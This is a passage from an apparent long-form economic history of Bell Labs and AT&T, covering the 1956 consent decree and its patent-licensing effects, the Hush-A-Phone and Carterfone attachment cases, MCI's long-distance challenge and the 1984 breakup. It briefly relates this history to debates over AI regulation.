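Secure funding also didn't always mean freedom to explore. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky detected radio waves from the Milky Way while studying static on radio telephone links. Management barred him from pursuing the discovery because astronomy was not part of the Labs' business. Decades later Penzias and Robert Wilson won a Nobel Prize for radio astronomy they did there. The Labs' managers also saw no value in the Arpanet, the military-funded computer network that led to the internet.

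The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that regulated telephone prices made Bell Labs possible. Guaranteed revenue let the Labs plan decades ahead, and common ownership gave its researchers good problems and a way to put the answers to use. Unusual hiring conditions, war work and Kelly's judgment did much to turn a good industrial laboratory into an exceptional one. Protection from competition helped invention but hindered the spread of new products, which a count of Nobel Prizes doesn't measure.

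### After 1984

In 1974 William Baker, then the Labs' president, warned a Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories." The Bell System was broken up ten years later, which tested his prediction.

AT&T kept Western Electric and most of the Labs. The local companies, now grouped into seven independent regional firms, stopped paying the licence fee and set up their own research organisation, Bellcore. AT&T could still fund research from its long-distance revenue, but it now had to compete for that revenue with MCI and Sprint.

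Little changed at first after the Bell System was broken up. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, combined the figures for the separate companies and found no major change in staff or funding, although he expected the Labs to become more secretive and worried about whether the funding would last. According to Noll's figures, reported by the National Research Council, the number of researchers at the former Bell companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to about 1,920 in 1997. It then fell to 1,570 in 2001. Total research and development spending rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but consumer prices roughly doubled over those years, so real spending barely changed.

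The kind of research done at Bell Labs changed before the amount did. According to the National Research Council, long-term, open-ended research there began to decline with the breakup, because AT&T now expected lower prices and a shrinking share of the market. Thompson's *Bell Labs* also describes a gradual shift towards products. For a business, this was partly an improvement. When AT&T split again in 1996, most of the Labs went to Lucent Technologies, its renamed manufacturing arm, while about a quarter of the research staff formed AT&T Labs. Lucent set up a group to turn inventions outside its main business into new companies. The group had funded nine by mid-1998, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs*, and under the old system such inventions might have stayed in the lab.

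The steep fall came after the telecommunications boom collapsed in 2001. Managers estimated that the Labs' research budget dropped from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million in 2003, and Lucent closed whole departments, including statistics and economics. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, and Finland's Nokia now owns the Labs.

Baker was therefore at least partly right that Bell Labs would decline, but wrong about how quickly. It survived for seventeen years after losing most of its guaranteed revenue, but could not keep its old form through a bad slump. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Bell's successor companies took out fewer patents after 1984, but their number of top inventions did not fall, and telecommunications patenting by American inventors as a whole increased.

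Noll (1991), in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, proposed a way to keep the guaranteed research money without the monopoly. Noll argued that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research while its competitors paid little, and proposed taxing the gross revenue of every telecommunications company to fund a national research institute. At 0.3 percent, the tax would have taken the same share of revenue that the Bell System spent on research in the 1960s. It would have paid the scientists, but they would have had no factory of their own to build their inventions and no network ready to use them.

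## What did the 1956 consent decree take from AT&T, and what did it do for innovation?

On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in a federal court in New Jersey, accusing them of monopolising the manufacture and sale of telephone equipment. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of that equipment and sold it mainly to the Bell telephone companies, which had exclusive supply contracts with it. The complaint also charged that the Bell System used its patents against competitors, for instance by refusing to let the telegraph industry use its basic patents on the vacuum tube.

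*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1949 the government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. The government also wanted the Bell telephone companies to buy their equipment through competitive bidding, and AT&T to license all its patents to anyone at reasonable royalties. In the 1956 decree, AT&T agreed to license its patents but kept Western Electric.

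### How AT&T avoided a breakup

Very little happened in court during those seven years. When Judge Greene ruled on AT&T's later breakup in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983), he used a congressional report to reconstruct what had happened outside court.

On February 28, 1952, Mervin Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, met Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to ask for help in suspending the case until the Korean War ended. The Defense Department had good reasons to listen, since Bell Labs had worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War and the Bell System was now running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Watzinger and colleagues write that AT&T got its suspension, while Greene writes that the Attorney General refused one. Either way, the court file has no entry between the autumn of 1951 and April 1953. AT&T then got another two months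 to hand over material that the government had requested in 1951.

The Eisenhower administration was friendlier to AT&T. On June 27, 1953, AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, talked to the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum, Brownell wanted "to get rid of the case" and thought the company could easily find practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. Price was AT&T's lawyer and wrote the memorandum eight months after the conversation, but the settlement fits his account well.

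AT&T then asked the Defense Department to intervene again. Charles Wilson, Lovett's successor, sent Brownell a hand-delivered letter, drafted by AT&T, warning that the loss of Western Electric would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

In the middle of 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept. The only major one was patent licensing at reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, the head of the department's antitrust division, had just called such licensing "only good window dressing", since Western Electric was already too far ahead for competitors to catch up. (Watzinger and colleagues mistake Barnes for the judge in the case.) But in December 1955 the department told AT&T it would consider a decree along the lines AT&T had suggested, and Barnes signed the final version for the government. He later said it was enough to confine AT&T to a regulated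 business.

The judge approved the decree on January 24, 1956, after a brief hearing with no testimony. AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called the terms "severe" but was pleased that research, manufacturing and telephone service would stay together, according to *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next*, a report in the trade magazine Broadcasting-Telecasting. Investors don't seem to have found the terms severe. Watzinger and colleagues show that AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to other Dow Jones companies in early 1954, around the date of Price's memorandum, and kept that gain when the decree arrived. The memorandum was private, so the rise may have had another cause. Still, if investors had expected the settlement to hurt AT&T, the shares should have fallen at some point before or after it, and they did not.

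A House subcommittee began investigating the settlement in 1957. In its January 1959 report, the subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier. It blamed the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's unwillingness to pursue the case. Justice Department staff resented the outcome well into the 1970s, according to History of Computer Communications.

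### The terms

The 1956 consent decree is more complicated than the common summary that AT&T had to give its patents away. Western Electric (1964) reprinted the full text in a handbook for its new managers.

| Subject | Rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patents issued before January 24, 1956 | Free licences for any applicant, if the patents came under AT&T's 1932 exchange agreements with General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse | Those three companies paid reasonable royalties unless they licensed their own patents free in return |
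| All other patents, including future ones | Licences for any applicant at reasonable royalties | None for particular applicants |
| Technical information | Manufacturing drawings and specifications for licensees, at a reasonable charge | Nothing for foreign-controlled companies; government limits for national security |
| AT&T's own business | Regulated communications services only | Work for the federal government, experiments with new communications services, circuits for other carriers, directory advertising, "incidental" businesses |
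| Western Electric's manufacturing | Only the types of equipment that Bell companies used to provide regulated service, with three years to stop making anything else | Equipment for the government, machinery for making or installing telephone equipment, the artificial larynx, by-products of scrap |

To get a free licence, an applicant had to let AT&T use the applicant's own patents on communications equipment, for which AT&T would pay reasonable royalties. If the two sides could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one, and AT&T then had to prove that the figure it wanted was reasonable. At least on paper, a newcomer therefore did not have to accept AT&T's opening price or match its legal budget through years of bargaining.

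The decree also required Western Electric to keep accounts that gave a valid basis for working out what its equipment cost, which would help regulators who struggled to check its prices. Western Electric could not buy another maker of telephone equipment without the court's permission. The government could ask the court at any time to order Western Electric to sell telephone equipment to independent telephone companies on equal terms. But no clause required the Bell companies to buy equipment from other manufacturers.

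The decree defined AT&T's permitted business by regulation rather than by technology. AT&T could offer communications services whose charges were "subject to public regulation". If a substantial number of states stopped regulating those charges, the government could ask for changes to the decree on that ground alone. This fits Barnes's explanation that the government had given up on separating the companies and was relying on the FCC and the state commissions to control the monopoly it left in place.

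### What happened to the patents

The trade press expected AT&T to release about 8,600 patents. Watzinger and colleagues, working from a list in the congressional hearings, counted 7,820, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. About 42 percent were most likely to be useful in making telephone equipment. The rest were in fields such as electronics, measuring instruments and motor vehicles. Bell Labs had entered these fields through war work and basic research, but AT&T did not compete in them.

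The economists used citations to measure whether other companies built on these inventions. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those patents are free to use. More citations to Bell's patents would suggest that more inventors were using Bell's technology.

Bell's patents were already cited more than most, so comparing them with the average patent would have been misleading. Watzinger and colleagues instead matched each Bell patent published before the lawsuit with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations before 1949. They found matches for 4,533 of the 4,731 Bell patents, using 70,180 control patents. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954. The Bell patents then received more citations from 1955 until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

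To put a number on the gap, the economists estimated

Citations per year = *a* + *b* × Bell + *c* × After + *d* × (Bell × After)

where Bell is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a control, and After is 1 for the years 1955 to 1960 and 0 for 1949 to 1954. The coefficient *c* captures the change that affected all patents, mainly because older patents get fewer citations. The coefficient *d* captures the extra change for Bell patents, which is the effect of the decree if nothing else happened to those patents alone.

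The estimates were 0.183 for *a*, −0.004 for *b*, −0.064 for *c* and 0.020 for *d*. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received 0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year from other companies. The decree raised this to 0.135, an increase of 17 percent. Across all 7,820 patents and the six years, that is about 940 extra citations, or roughly one for every eight patents.

The effect began a year before the decree, which early signs of a settlement may explain. AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, and the New York Times reported in May 1955 that settlement talks were under way. AT&T seems to have been preparing for a settlement too. From the first half of 1955, its pending applications took unusually long to become published patents, and a patent issued after the decree could still earn royalties.

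The best evidence that the licences caused the rise in citations to Bell patents is probably that companies which already had patent agreements with AT&T did not cite them more often. These companies were General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph. They accounted for 12 percent of the citations and gained little or nothing from the decree. If something else had made Bell's technology more useful in 1955, their citations should have increased too.

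About 70 percent of the increase in citations to Bell patents came from young and small companies and individual inventors, who had supplied only a third of all citations to those patents. Watzinger and colleagues counted a company or inventor as young and small if its first patent was less than ten years old and it had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from this group rose by 32 percent, while citations from everyone else rose by about 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

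AT&T's old royalties do not look high enough to explain this. It had usually charged between 1 and 6 percent of a product's selling price, and less if the other company offered patents in exchange. Large electronics companies had patents to trade, but a new company had none and had to negotiate with the largest private company in the world. The decree removed the need to negotiate as well as the royalty.

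Compulsory licensing could also have reduced innovation by making research less worthwhile for AT&T. Bell built on its own older patents a little less after 1955, but the fall was smaller than the rise among other companies. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Telephone customers were paying for most of the Labs' work, so AT&T did not need patent income to justify it. Its research moved towards telephones, the only business it was now allowed to be in. Watzinger and colleagues would be surprised if other companies usually reacted so mildly to losing their patents. A company that has to recover its research costs in a competitive market would probably react more strongly.

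### Free patents, but few customers

Almost none of the extra citations came from patents on telephone equipment, although the lawsuit had been about that market. The economists sorted the citing patents by how likely manufacturers were to use them in telephone equipment, and the increase in citations was smaller where that use was more likely. Young and small companies cited Bell patents significantly more often outside telecommunications but not within it.

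The most likely reason is foreclosure, the use of control over one market to shut rivals out of a connected one. In 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of its long-distance facilities, and it supplied its own equipment.

Suppose two new companies take free licences on the same Bell amplifier. One builds it into a laboratory instrument, which it can sell to any university or factory. The other builds a better amplifier for telephone lines. The Bell companies already get theirs from Western Electric, so the second company has to recover its costs from the independent telephone companies, which have 15 percent of the local facilities and hardly any long-distance lines. The free licence saves both companies the same royalty, but the second has too few customers to make its invention worthwhile. A witness made a similar point about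 the decree to Congress, saying it was "rather a useless thing" to have permission to make equipment that nobody would buy. Bell companies also refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made.

In the patent data, telephone equipment gained least from licensing, as we would expect if foreclosure was harmful and continued. If foreclosure had been harmless, licensing should have helped inventors about equally in every industry. Telephone equipment should have gained most if licensing had ended a harmful foreclosure, because its inventors would have received both the technology and the customers.

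This assumes that free licences would otherwise have been equally useful in every field, which may not be true. Watzinger and colleagues considered whether telephone technology had few promising ideas left to develop, and found no sign of that in Bell's own patents. The companies best able to use Bell's telephone patents may already have had access to them. RCA and International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, were in communications and had their agreements before 1956. AT&T's decision to concentrate its research on telephones may also have made the field less attractive to newcomers. Neither explanation seems as strong as the lack of customers, but the data do not rule them out.

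### How much can citations tell us?

Citations are a rough measure of innovation. Patent examiners add some of them, so a citation does not prove that the inventor had seen the earlier patent. A company that keeps its methods secret, or sells a new product without patenting it, does not appear in the data. Inventors might also have switched from another company's expensive technology to Bell's free one, which would raise citations to Bell without producing more inventions. Watzinger and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their result.

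Their estimate of the patents' monetary value is weaker. They valued the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, assuming that none of the inventions would have existed without the free licences. They also based the value of a typical patent on stock market reactions. But most of the increase came from small companies and individuals, many of whom had no traded shares, and their patents may have been worth much more or less than those of large companies.

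In a separate test, Watzinger and colleagues counted patents instead of citations. They divided technology into 6,276 narrow subclasses, 1,209 of which contained at least one of the licensed Bell patents. From 1955 to 1960, companies other than Bell filed about 2.5 more applications a year in each of those subclasses than the trend elsewhere would predict, an increase of roughly 25 percent. The increase lasted after the Bell patents had expired. It was smaller in telephone equipment, at 1.4 applications.

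This test is less convincing than the matched comparison. Before the decree, the subclasses with Bell patents already had more than four times as many applications as the others, and these busier fields might have grown faster anyway. The increase also began in 1953, when no settlement was in sight. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), likewise reports a lasting rise in innovation, and only outside telecommunications. There is good evidence that the decree helped newcomers use Bell's technology for several years, but how much it added to American innovation over the following decades is far less certain.

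### The transistor licences of 1952

The early start in 1953 is probably related to the transistor. AT&T had begun to license it while the lawsuit was pending, and its managers did not want high prices to draw attention to the company's power.

In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium where Bell explained how transistors worked. The visitors also toured the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric made the transistors. Thirty companies then bought licences on standard terms. Each paid a non-refundable $25,000 advance, which AT&T would deduct from later royalties. The royalty had been 5 percent of the transistor's selling price in 1950, and at that rate the advance covered the first $500,000 of sales. AT&T cut the royalty to 2 percent in 1953, and the decree cut it to zero in 1956.

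The symposia and standard licences came four years before the free licences, so economists can compare their effects. Watzinger and colleagues found that, starting in 1953, citations to transistor patents rose by about 52 percent relative to similar patents, with no further jump when the royalty ended. In a more detailed study of the transistor, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) found that its use spread dramatically after 1952, including into other technologies, and that both the symposia and the licences played important parts. They also found that later royalty cuts did not speed up the spread.

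The 52 percent figure is shaky because it rests on just 204 patents and on finding ordinary patents that would have done as well as one of the century's great inventions. But the timing suggests that companies were willing to pay a modest royalty once AT&T offered everyone the same terms and showed them how to make the invention. The decree's requirement to supply drawings and specifications may therefore have mattered as much as the free patents, at least for technology that was hard to copy from a patent alone.

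The lawsuit gave AT&T one reason to share, but Jack Morton, who led the work on producing transistors in quantity, also argued that Bell would benefit from advances that other companies made. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, gave the suit more of the credit, saying it allowed independent chip makers "to really get started". He also connected Bell's liberal licensing with the departures of Bell scientists Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, who started his own company in Palo Alto.

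These departures were important for the chip industry, but they don't explain the 17 percent rise in citations to Bell's patents as a whole. Watzinger and colleagues found that the rise came from inventors with no connection to Bell. Former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited the patents less than before, perhaps because they already had good access to the technology.

The transistor example suggests that AT&T licensed its patents most generously while the government was still threatening to take Western Electric away. The decree made such licensing mandatory and extended it to thousands of less famous patents, but it also ended the threat of losing Western Electric.

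### Keeping AT&T out of computing

The decree confined AT&T to regulated communications, which kept it out of the commercial computer business just as that business was beginning. Western Electric could still build computers to run the telephone network and sell to the government, but AT&T could not sell data processing to a bank or compete with IBM for customers.

The restriction probably helped the companies that used AT&T's patents. A start-up that built a product on Bell technology did not have to worry that Western Electric would soon make the same product, with more money and better engineers. The 17 percent rise that the patent study found may reflect both the free licences and the restriction, because they began on the same day and applied to the same company. The transistor evidence suggests that licensing could encourage innovation without the restriction, because citations to those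 patents rose while AT&T was still free to enter other industries.

Unix, which Bell Labs researchers began writing in 1969, shows how the restriction affected software. An operating system was not a regulated communications service, and AT&T did not try to sell Unix as an ordinary commercial product. In the 1970s it licensed the source code to universities for small fees and provided no support. Students could read the code, fix it and exchange their improvements, and the University of California, Berkeley, developed its own influential version.

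The patent clauses did not force AT&T to share Unix, because they covered only patents and the drawings for Western Electric's equipment. But the decree's restriction on AT&T's business removed much of the commercial reason for keeping Unix secret. The settlement that broke up the Bell System cancelled the 1956 decree, and AT&T then sold Unix commercially and charged much more for it.

The harm the restriction did to innovation is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the computers that AT&T would have sold. AT&T had the transistor, some of the best computer scientists in the country and plenty of money. It might have become a serious rival to IBM, but it might also have used telephone revenue to drive out smaller computer companies.

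The boundary became harder to apply as computers and telephones merged. In 1980 the FCC decided that AT&T should sell customer equipment and data-processing services through a separate subsidiary, without the usual fixed price schedules. The Justice Department objected that the decree did not allow AT&T to offer services without regulated prices. AT&T risked violating the decree if it obeyed the FCC, so it went back to the New Jersey court.

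Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, ruled for AT&T. He reasoned that the charges remained "subject to" regulation because the FCC still had the power to regulate them, even if it chose to rely mostly on competition. He also rejected the argument that the decree limited Western Electric to the products it made in 1956, which would have stopped it from making electronic switches or optical fibre. The boundary had still become odd. In one of his examples, AT&T could probably sell a smoke alarm that telephoned the fire station, but perhaps not one that only made a noise.

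*On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* (Jamison, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the 1956 decrees to argue that governments should be careful about restricting successful companies, because they cannot foresee which technologies those companies will help to create. Jamison notes that the Justice Department settled its cases against AT&T and IBM in the same year as the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name and that Claude Shannon of Bell Labs helped to organise. Officials were thinking about telephones and punch-card machines, while a few researchers were already thinking about machines that could learn. Jamison accepts that no one can know whether the decrees slowed AI, and that governments can have good reasons to worry about market power.

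Jamison is right that the officials did not foresee where the decree would matter. They wanted to open the market for telephone equipment, but the licences did very little there, and the benefits appeared mostly in other industries. Still, the patent evidence supports a more favourable view of the decree than his. Newcomers used technology that AT&T had not been selling in their markets, and AT&T continued to do research. Computing seems to have gained too. In the test that counted patents, applications rose by 3.0 a year in computer subclasses with Bell patents and by 2.5 in the others, although the transistor licences of 1952 must have contributed.

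His warning applies better to the line-of-business restriction. Keeping a company out of an industry requires a boundary that will still make sense decades later, and by 1981 the Justice Department and the FCC could not agree on where the 1956 boundary was. A government can order a company to license its patents to all applicants without knowing who will use them or what they will make.

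## Why did the bargain break down?

The 1956 decree left AT&T in control of the local wires that ran into most American homes and offices. Anyone who wanted to sell a telephone or a long-distance call needed to connect to those wires, and AT&T decided who could. Over the next three decades, a few small companies challenged that control, and regulators and courts gradually sided with them.

### A plastic cup

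AT&T banned nearly all "foreign attachments", its term for devices that the telephone company had not supplied. Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, traces the ban to customers' contracts of 1899. By 1913 it was in AT&T's tariffs, the schedules of prices and conditions that a common carrier files with its regulator. The ban covered anything connected to the company's equipment "physically, by induction or otherwise". A Bell company that found such a device told the customer to remove it and could cut off the service.

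AT&T defended the ban on safety grounds. The telephone network was one connected machine, so a bad device in one office could in principle disturb other people's calls or injure a repair worker. AT&T argued that it could not take responsibility for the quality of the whole system unless it controlled every part.

The Hush-A-Phone was a poor target for this argument. It was a plastic cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and by 1950 about 40,000 were in use, compared with 35 million Bell telephones. Tran shows that the maker started the case, although many accounts say that AT&T sued. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, after Bell companies had warned customers and shops about the cup and some distributors had stopped selling it.

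The FCC took seven years to decide, including four years of inaction after the final oral argument. In December 1955 it ruled for AT&T. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the network and gave its users some privacy. But when a user pressed the cup tightly to the face, the voice heard at the other end lost up to 13 decibels, leaving about a twentieth of its power. The FCC counted this muffled sound as a "public detriment".

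A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece and speaking softly, which muffled the voice at least as much as the Hush-a-Phone did. Only the two people on the call could hear the difference. The ban therefore interfered with a customer's right to use the telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, Bazelon added that the procedure seemed unfair, because AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

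### From the Carterfone to the telephone jack

AT&T gave up as little as it could. According to Tran, its revised tariff of 1957 still banned every device that made an electrical connection, and it required proof that other devices were harmless.

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, came into conflict with the new tariff in 1959. His Carterfone let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. An operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset in a cradle, and the device carried the callers' voices between the two systems without being wired to the telephone line. Carter's company had sold 3,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966, while Bell companies told customers that the device was prohibited. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC.

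The telephone companies told the FCC that outside equipment would divide responsibility for faults. They also said it would slow progress, because its makers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban, for fear of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

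On June 26, 1968, the commissioners unanimously struck down the ban. Writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) said the tariff was unlawful because it prohibited "harmless as well as harmful devices" and because AT&T allowed its own equipment to do the same job. The telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. An owner whose device no longer met the standards would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

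AT&T's next tariffs let customers connect their own equipment, but generally only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. They also reserved the signals that control the network, such as dialling, for the telephone company's equipment. Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming harm without showing it. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC declined to suspend the tariffs, and Johnson dissented. Tran says that any company could sell telephone equipment after Carterfone, but leaves out the extra cost that the protective device created for AT&T's competitors.

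The safety argument was partly true. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could harm the network. A badly made device could put a dangerous voltage on the line. Too strong a signal could leak into neighbouring wires and spoil other calls, and false control signals could disrupt switching and billing. But the panel thought a programme of standards and certification could deal with these dangers just as effectively as AT&T's protective devices.

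State regulators remained worried. In April 1973 they published a study of 1,523 cases in which customers' own equipment had caused problems. History of Computer Communications recounts that they had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped the Carterfone decision would be reversed. A count of faults is also hard to interpret without knowing how often Bell's own telephones failed.

The FCC chose certification in the mid-1970s. A manufacturer could have its equipment tested against published electrical limits and register it, and the customer could plug it into a standard jack. AT&T asked Congress in 1976 for a law that would have reversed both Carterfone and Hush-A-Phone, but failed.

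All the real dangers were electrical effects that an engineer could measure where the device met the line, so a safety rule could set the same limits on voltage and signal strength for every device. AT&T's rule instead depended on who had supplied the device. It banned a harmless plastic cup and exempted AT&T's own equipment. AT&T's engineers may have sincerely feared for their network, but the rule they defended protected Western Electric's sales whether or not it protected calls. An AI developer that cites safety as a reason to exclude competitors would invite the same comparison between the danger and the rule.

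### MCI and the price of a local call

AT&T faced a more expensive challenge in long-distance service. Microwave radio could carry calls between cities on a chain of towers. In 1969 the FCC let a small company, MCI, build such a link between Chicago and St. Louis to provide private lines for businesses. MCI still needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' offices. The FCC noted that the existing companies had said they would not provide these connections voluntarily, and invited MCI to return if it needed an order requiring them to do so.

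MCI could offer lower prices partly because AT&T's long-distance prices included a subsidy. A customer's local line costs about the same to maintain however many calls it carries. Regulators charged a growing share of that cost to long-distance service, which kept monthly bills for local service low. Callers on busy routes that were cheap to serve, such as Chicago to St. Louis, also subsidized thinly used ones, because long-distance rates were still averaged nationally.

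Suppose AT&T charges 30 cents for a long-distance minute. Carrying the call costs 20 cents, and the other 10 cents subsidizes local bills. On 10 billion minutes a year, the subsidy comes to $1 billion, or $20 for each of 50 million lines. A new, less efficient company that spends 25 cents a minute can charge 28 cents and take AT&T's customers. If newcomers win a fifth of the traffic without paying towards the subsidy, it falls by $200 million a year. Regulators can add $4 a year to each line's local bill, or they can raise the subsidy charge on AT&T's remaining minutes from 10 to 12.5 cents, which will send more callers to its competitors.

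AT&T called this cream-skimming, and the example shows that it had a point, since a newcomer could charge less without having lower costs. But the subsidy had never been an explicit charge, and nobody had voted on its size. Once MCI asked for local connections, someone had to decide openly how much a long-distance company should pay towards local service.

In the mid-1970s MCI began to sell a service close to ordinary long-distance calling. A customer dialled a local number, entered a code, and could then reach any telephone in the cities MCI served. The FCC told MCI to stop because the commission thought it had authorised only private lines. An appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977, partly because the commission had assumed, without ever determining, that the public interest required a monopoly of ordinary long-distance service, which was AT&T's most profitable protection.

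### Telephones that were also computers

Computing also strained the bargain. The 1956 decree relied on regulators being able to tell communications from everything else. By the late 1960s, businesses were sending data between computers over telephone lines, and the Bell System's newest switches were computers. A machine that received a message, stored it, changed its format and sent it on was doing both communications and computing.

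The FCC opened an inquiry into the limits of its authority. History of Computer Communications reports that fifty-five corporations responded and that the FCC's staff lacked both the resources and the expertise to make sense of the responses. In early 1968 the FCC hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyze them, but the Carterfone decision came out before the analysis was ready.

Other companies could now sell equipment for AT&T's network, including the modems that connected computers to telephone lines, while the decree still kept AT&T out of the computer business. Judge Biunno's 1981 ruling loosened this restriction, but only a new settlement could remove it entirely.

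### The suit and the settlement

On November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T again, charging that the Bell System had kept competing long-distance companies off its local network, refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steered its own equipment purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked for a dismissal. Greene (1981) considered the motion at length in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* and denied it, which gave AT&T good reason to expect that it would lose.

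The Defense Department pressed for a settlement that would keep AT&T together, as it had in the 1950s. This time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs".

Baxter's theory was that regulation itself gave AT&T a motive to exclude competitors. A local telephone company with a capped return cannot charge the high prices that an unregulated monopoly could, so it has to look for profit elsewhere. If the same group also sells long-distance calls and equipment, it can favour those businesses by delaying a competitor's connection or by paying its own factory too much for a switch. It can also charge some of those businesses' costs to local customers, who have no other provider. The *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, by a lawyer for AT&T, later described the problem in similar terms, with the local exchanges as natural monopolies owned by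 a company that also ran competitive businesses dependent on them.

A regulator could in theory forbid each of these practices. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, consider it debatable whether AT&T had an incentive to exclude anyone, given that the FCC was supposed to stop it. The FCC's record favours Baxter. It took seven years to rule on the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup, and ruled wrongly, and it didn't allow the Carterfone until nine years after its launch. A local company with no long-distance or manufacturing business would have much less reason to obstruct anyone, so the regulator would have less obstruction to catch.

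AT&T and the government announced their settlement on January 8, 1982. Greene approved a modified version that August, and it took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which the settlement grouped into seven independent regional firms known as the Baby Bells. AT&T kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional firms had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. They could not manufacture equipment, offer most long-distance service or sell information services.

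The settlement also benefited AT&T by releasing it from the 1956 restrictions. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that the chance to enter computing may have helped persuade AT&T to settle. The economist Robert Crandall offers another explanation in *Efficiency and Productivity*, an exchange with Nadiri and two other economists a few years after the breakup. He reasons that AT&T must have valued the links between research, manufacturing and long-distance service very highly, or it would have offered to give up Western Electric and Bell Labs instead. AT&T chose to keep Western Electric, its manufacturer, in both 1956 and 1982, but in 1982 that meant giving up the local monopoly on which the whole bargain had rested.

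The settlement largely moved line-of-business restrictions from AT&T to the regional firms rather than abolishing them. Crandall complained in the late 1980s that nobody had a plan for lifting the new restrictions.

### Who paid more, and who paid less?

Critics had predicted that the breakup would raise telephone bills. The price indexes that Crandall collected, adjusted for general inflation, show that local and long-distance prices moved in opposite directions:

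| Year | All service | Local | Interstate long-distance | In-state long-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1980 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| 1983 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| 1986 | 86.1 | 106.0 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| 1988 | 79.0 | 104.6 | 44.4 | 60.9 |

From 1983 to 1988, local service became about 21 percent more expensive in real terms, while interstate calls became 40 percent cheaper. Households that rarely made interstate calls were probably worse off.

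The breakup explains only part of this. Local prices had been rising since 1980, as companies tried to catch up with the inflation of the 1970s. The FCC then deliberately shifted part of the cost of local lines from long-distance companies to a monthly charge on customers. Gerald Faulhaber, another of the four economists, adds that state regulators feared for the local companies' survival after the settlement and granted them generous rate increases. He also guesses that long-distance prices fell more because the FCC made AT&T pass on its savings than because of competition from MCI. If so, much of the change came from moving costs that long-distance prices had covered onto local bills.

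The evidence on efficiency is weaker. Crandall found that the industry cut its workforce by 18 percent between 1981 and 1986, while output per hour kept growing at about 5 percent a year. His broader productivity measure, which also counts capital and materials, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1971 to 1983 and 3.2 percent from 1984 to 1987. He suspects the accounting changes of 1984 distorted the later figure. Ishaq Nadiri replies that productivity had grown even faster in 1978 and 1979, before the breakup. These numbers give some reason to doubt the predictions of disaster, but they don't show that the breakup made the industry more efficient.

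### What competition did for equipment

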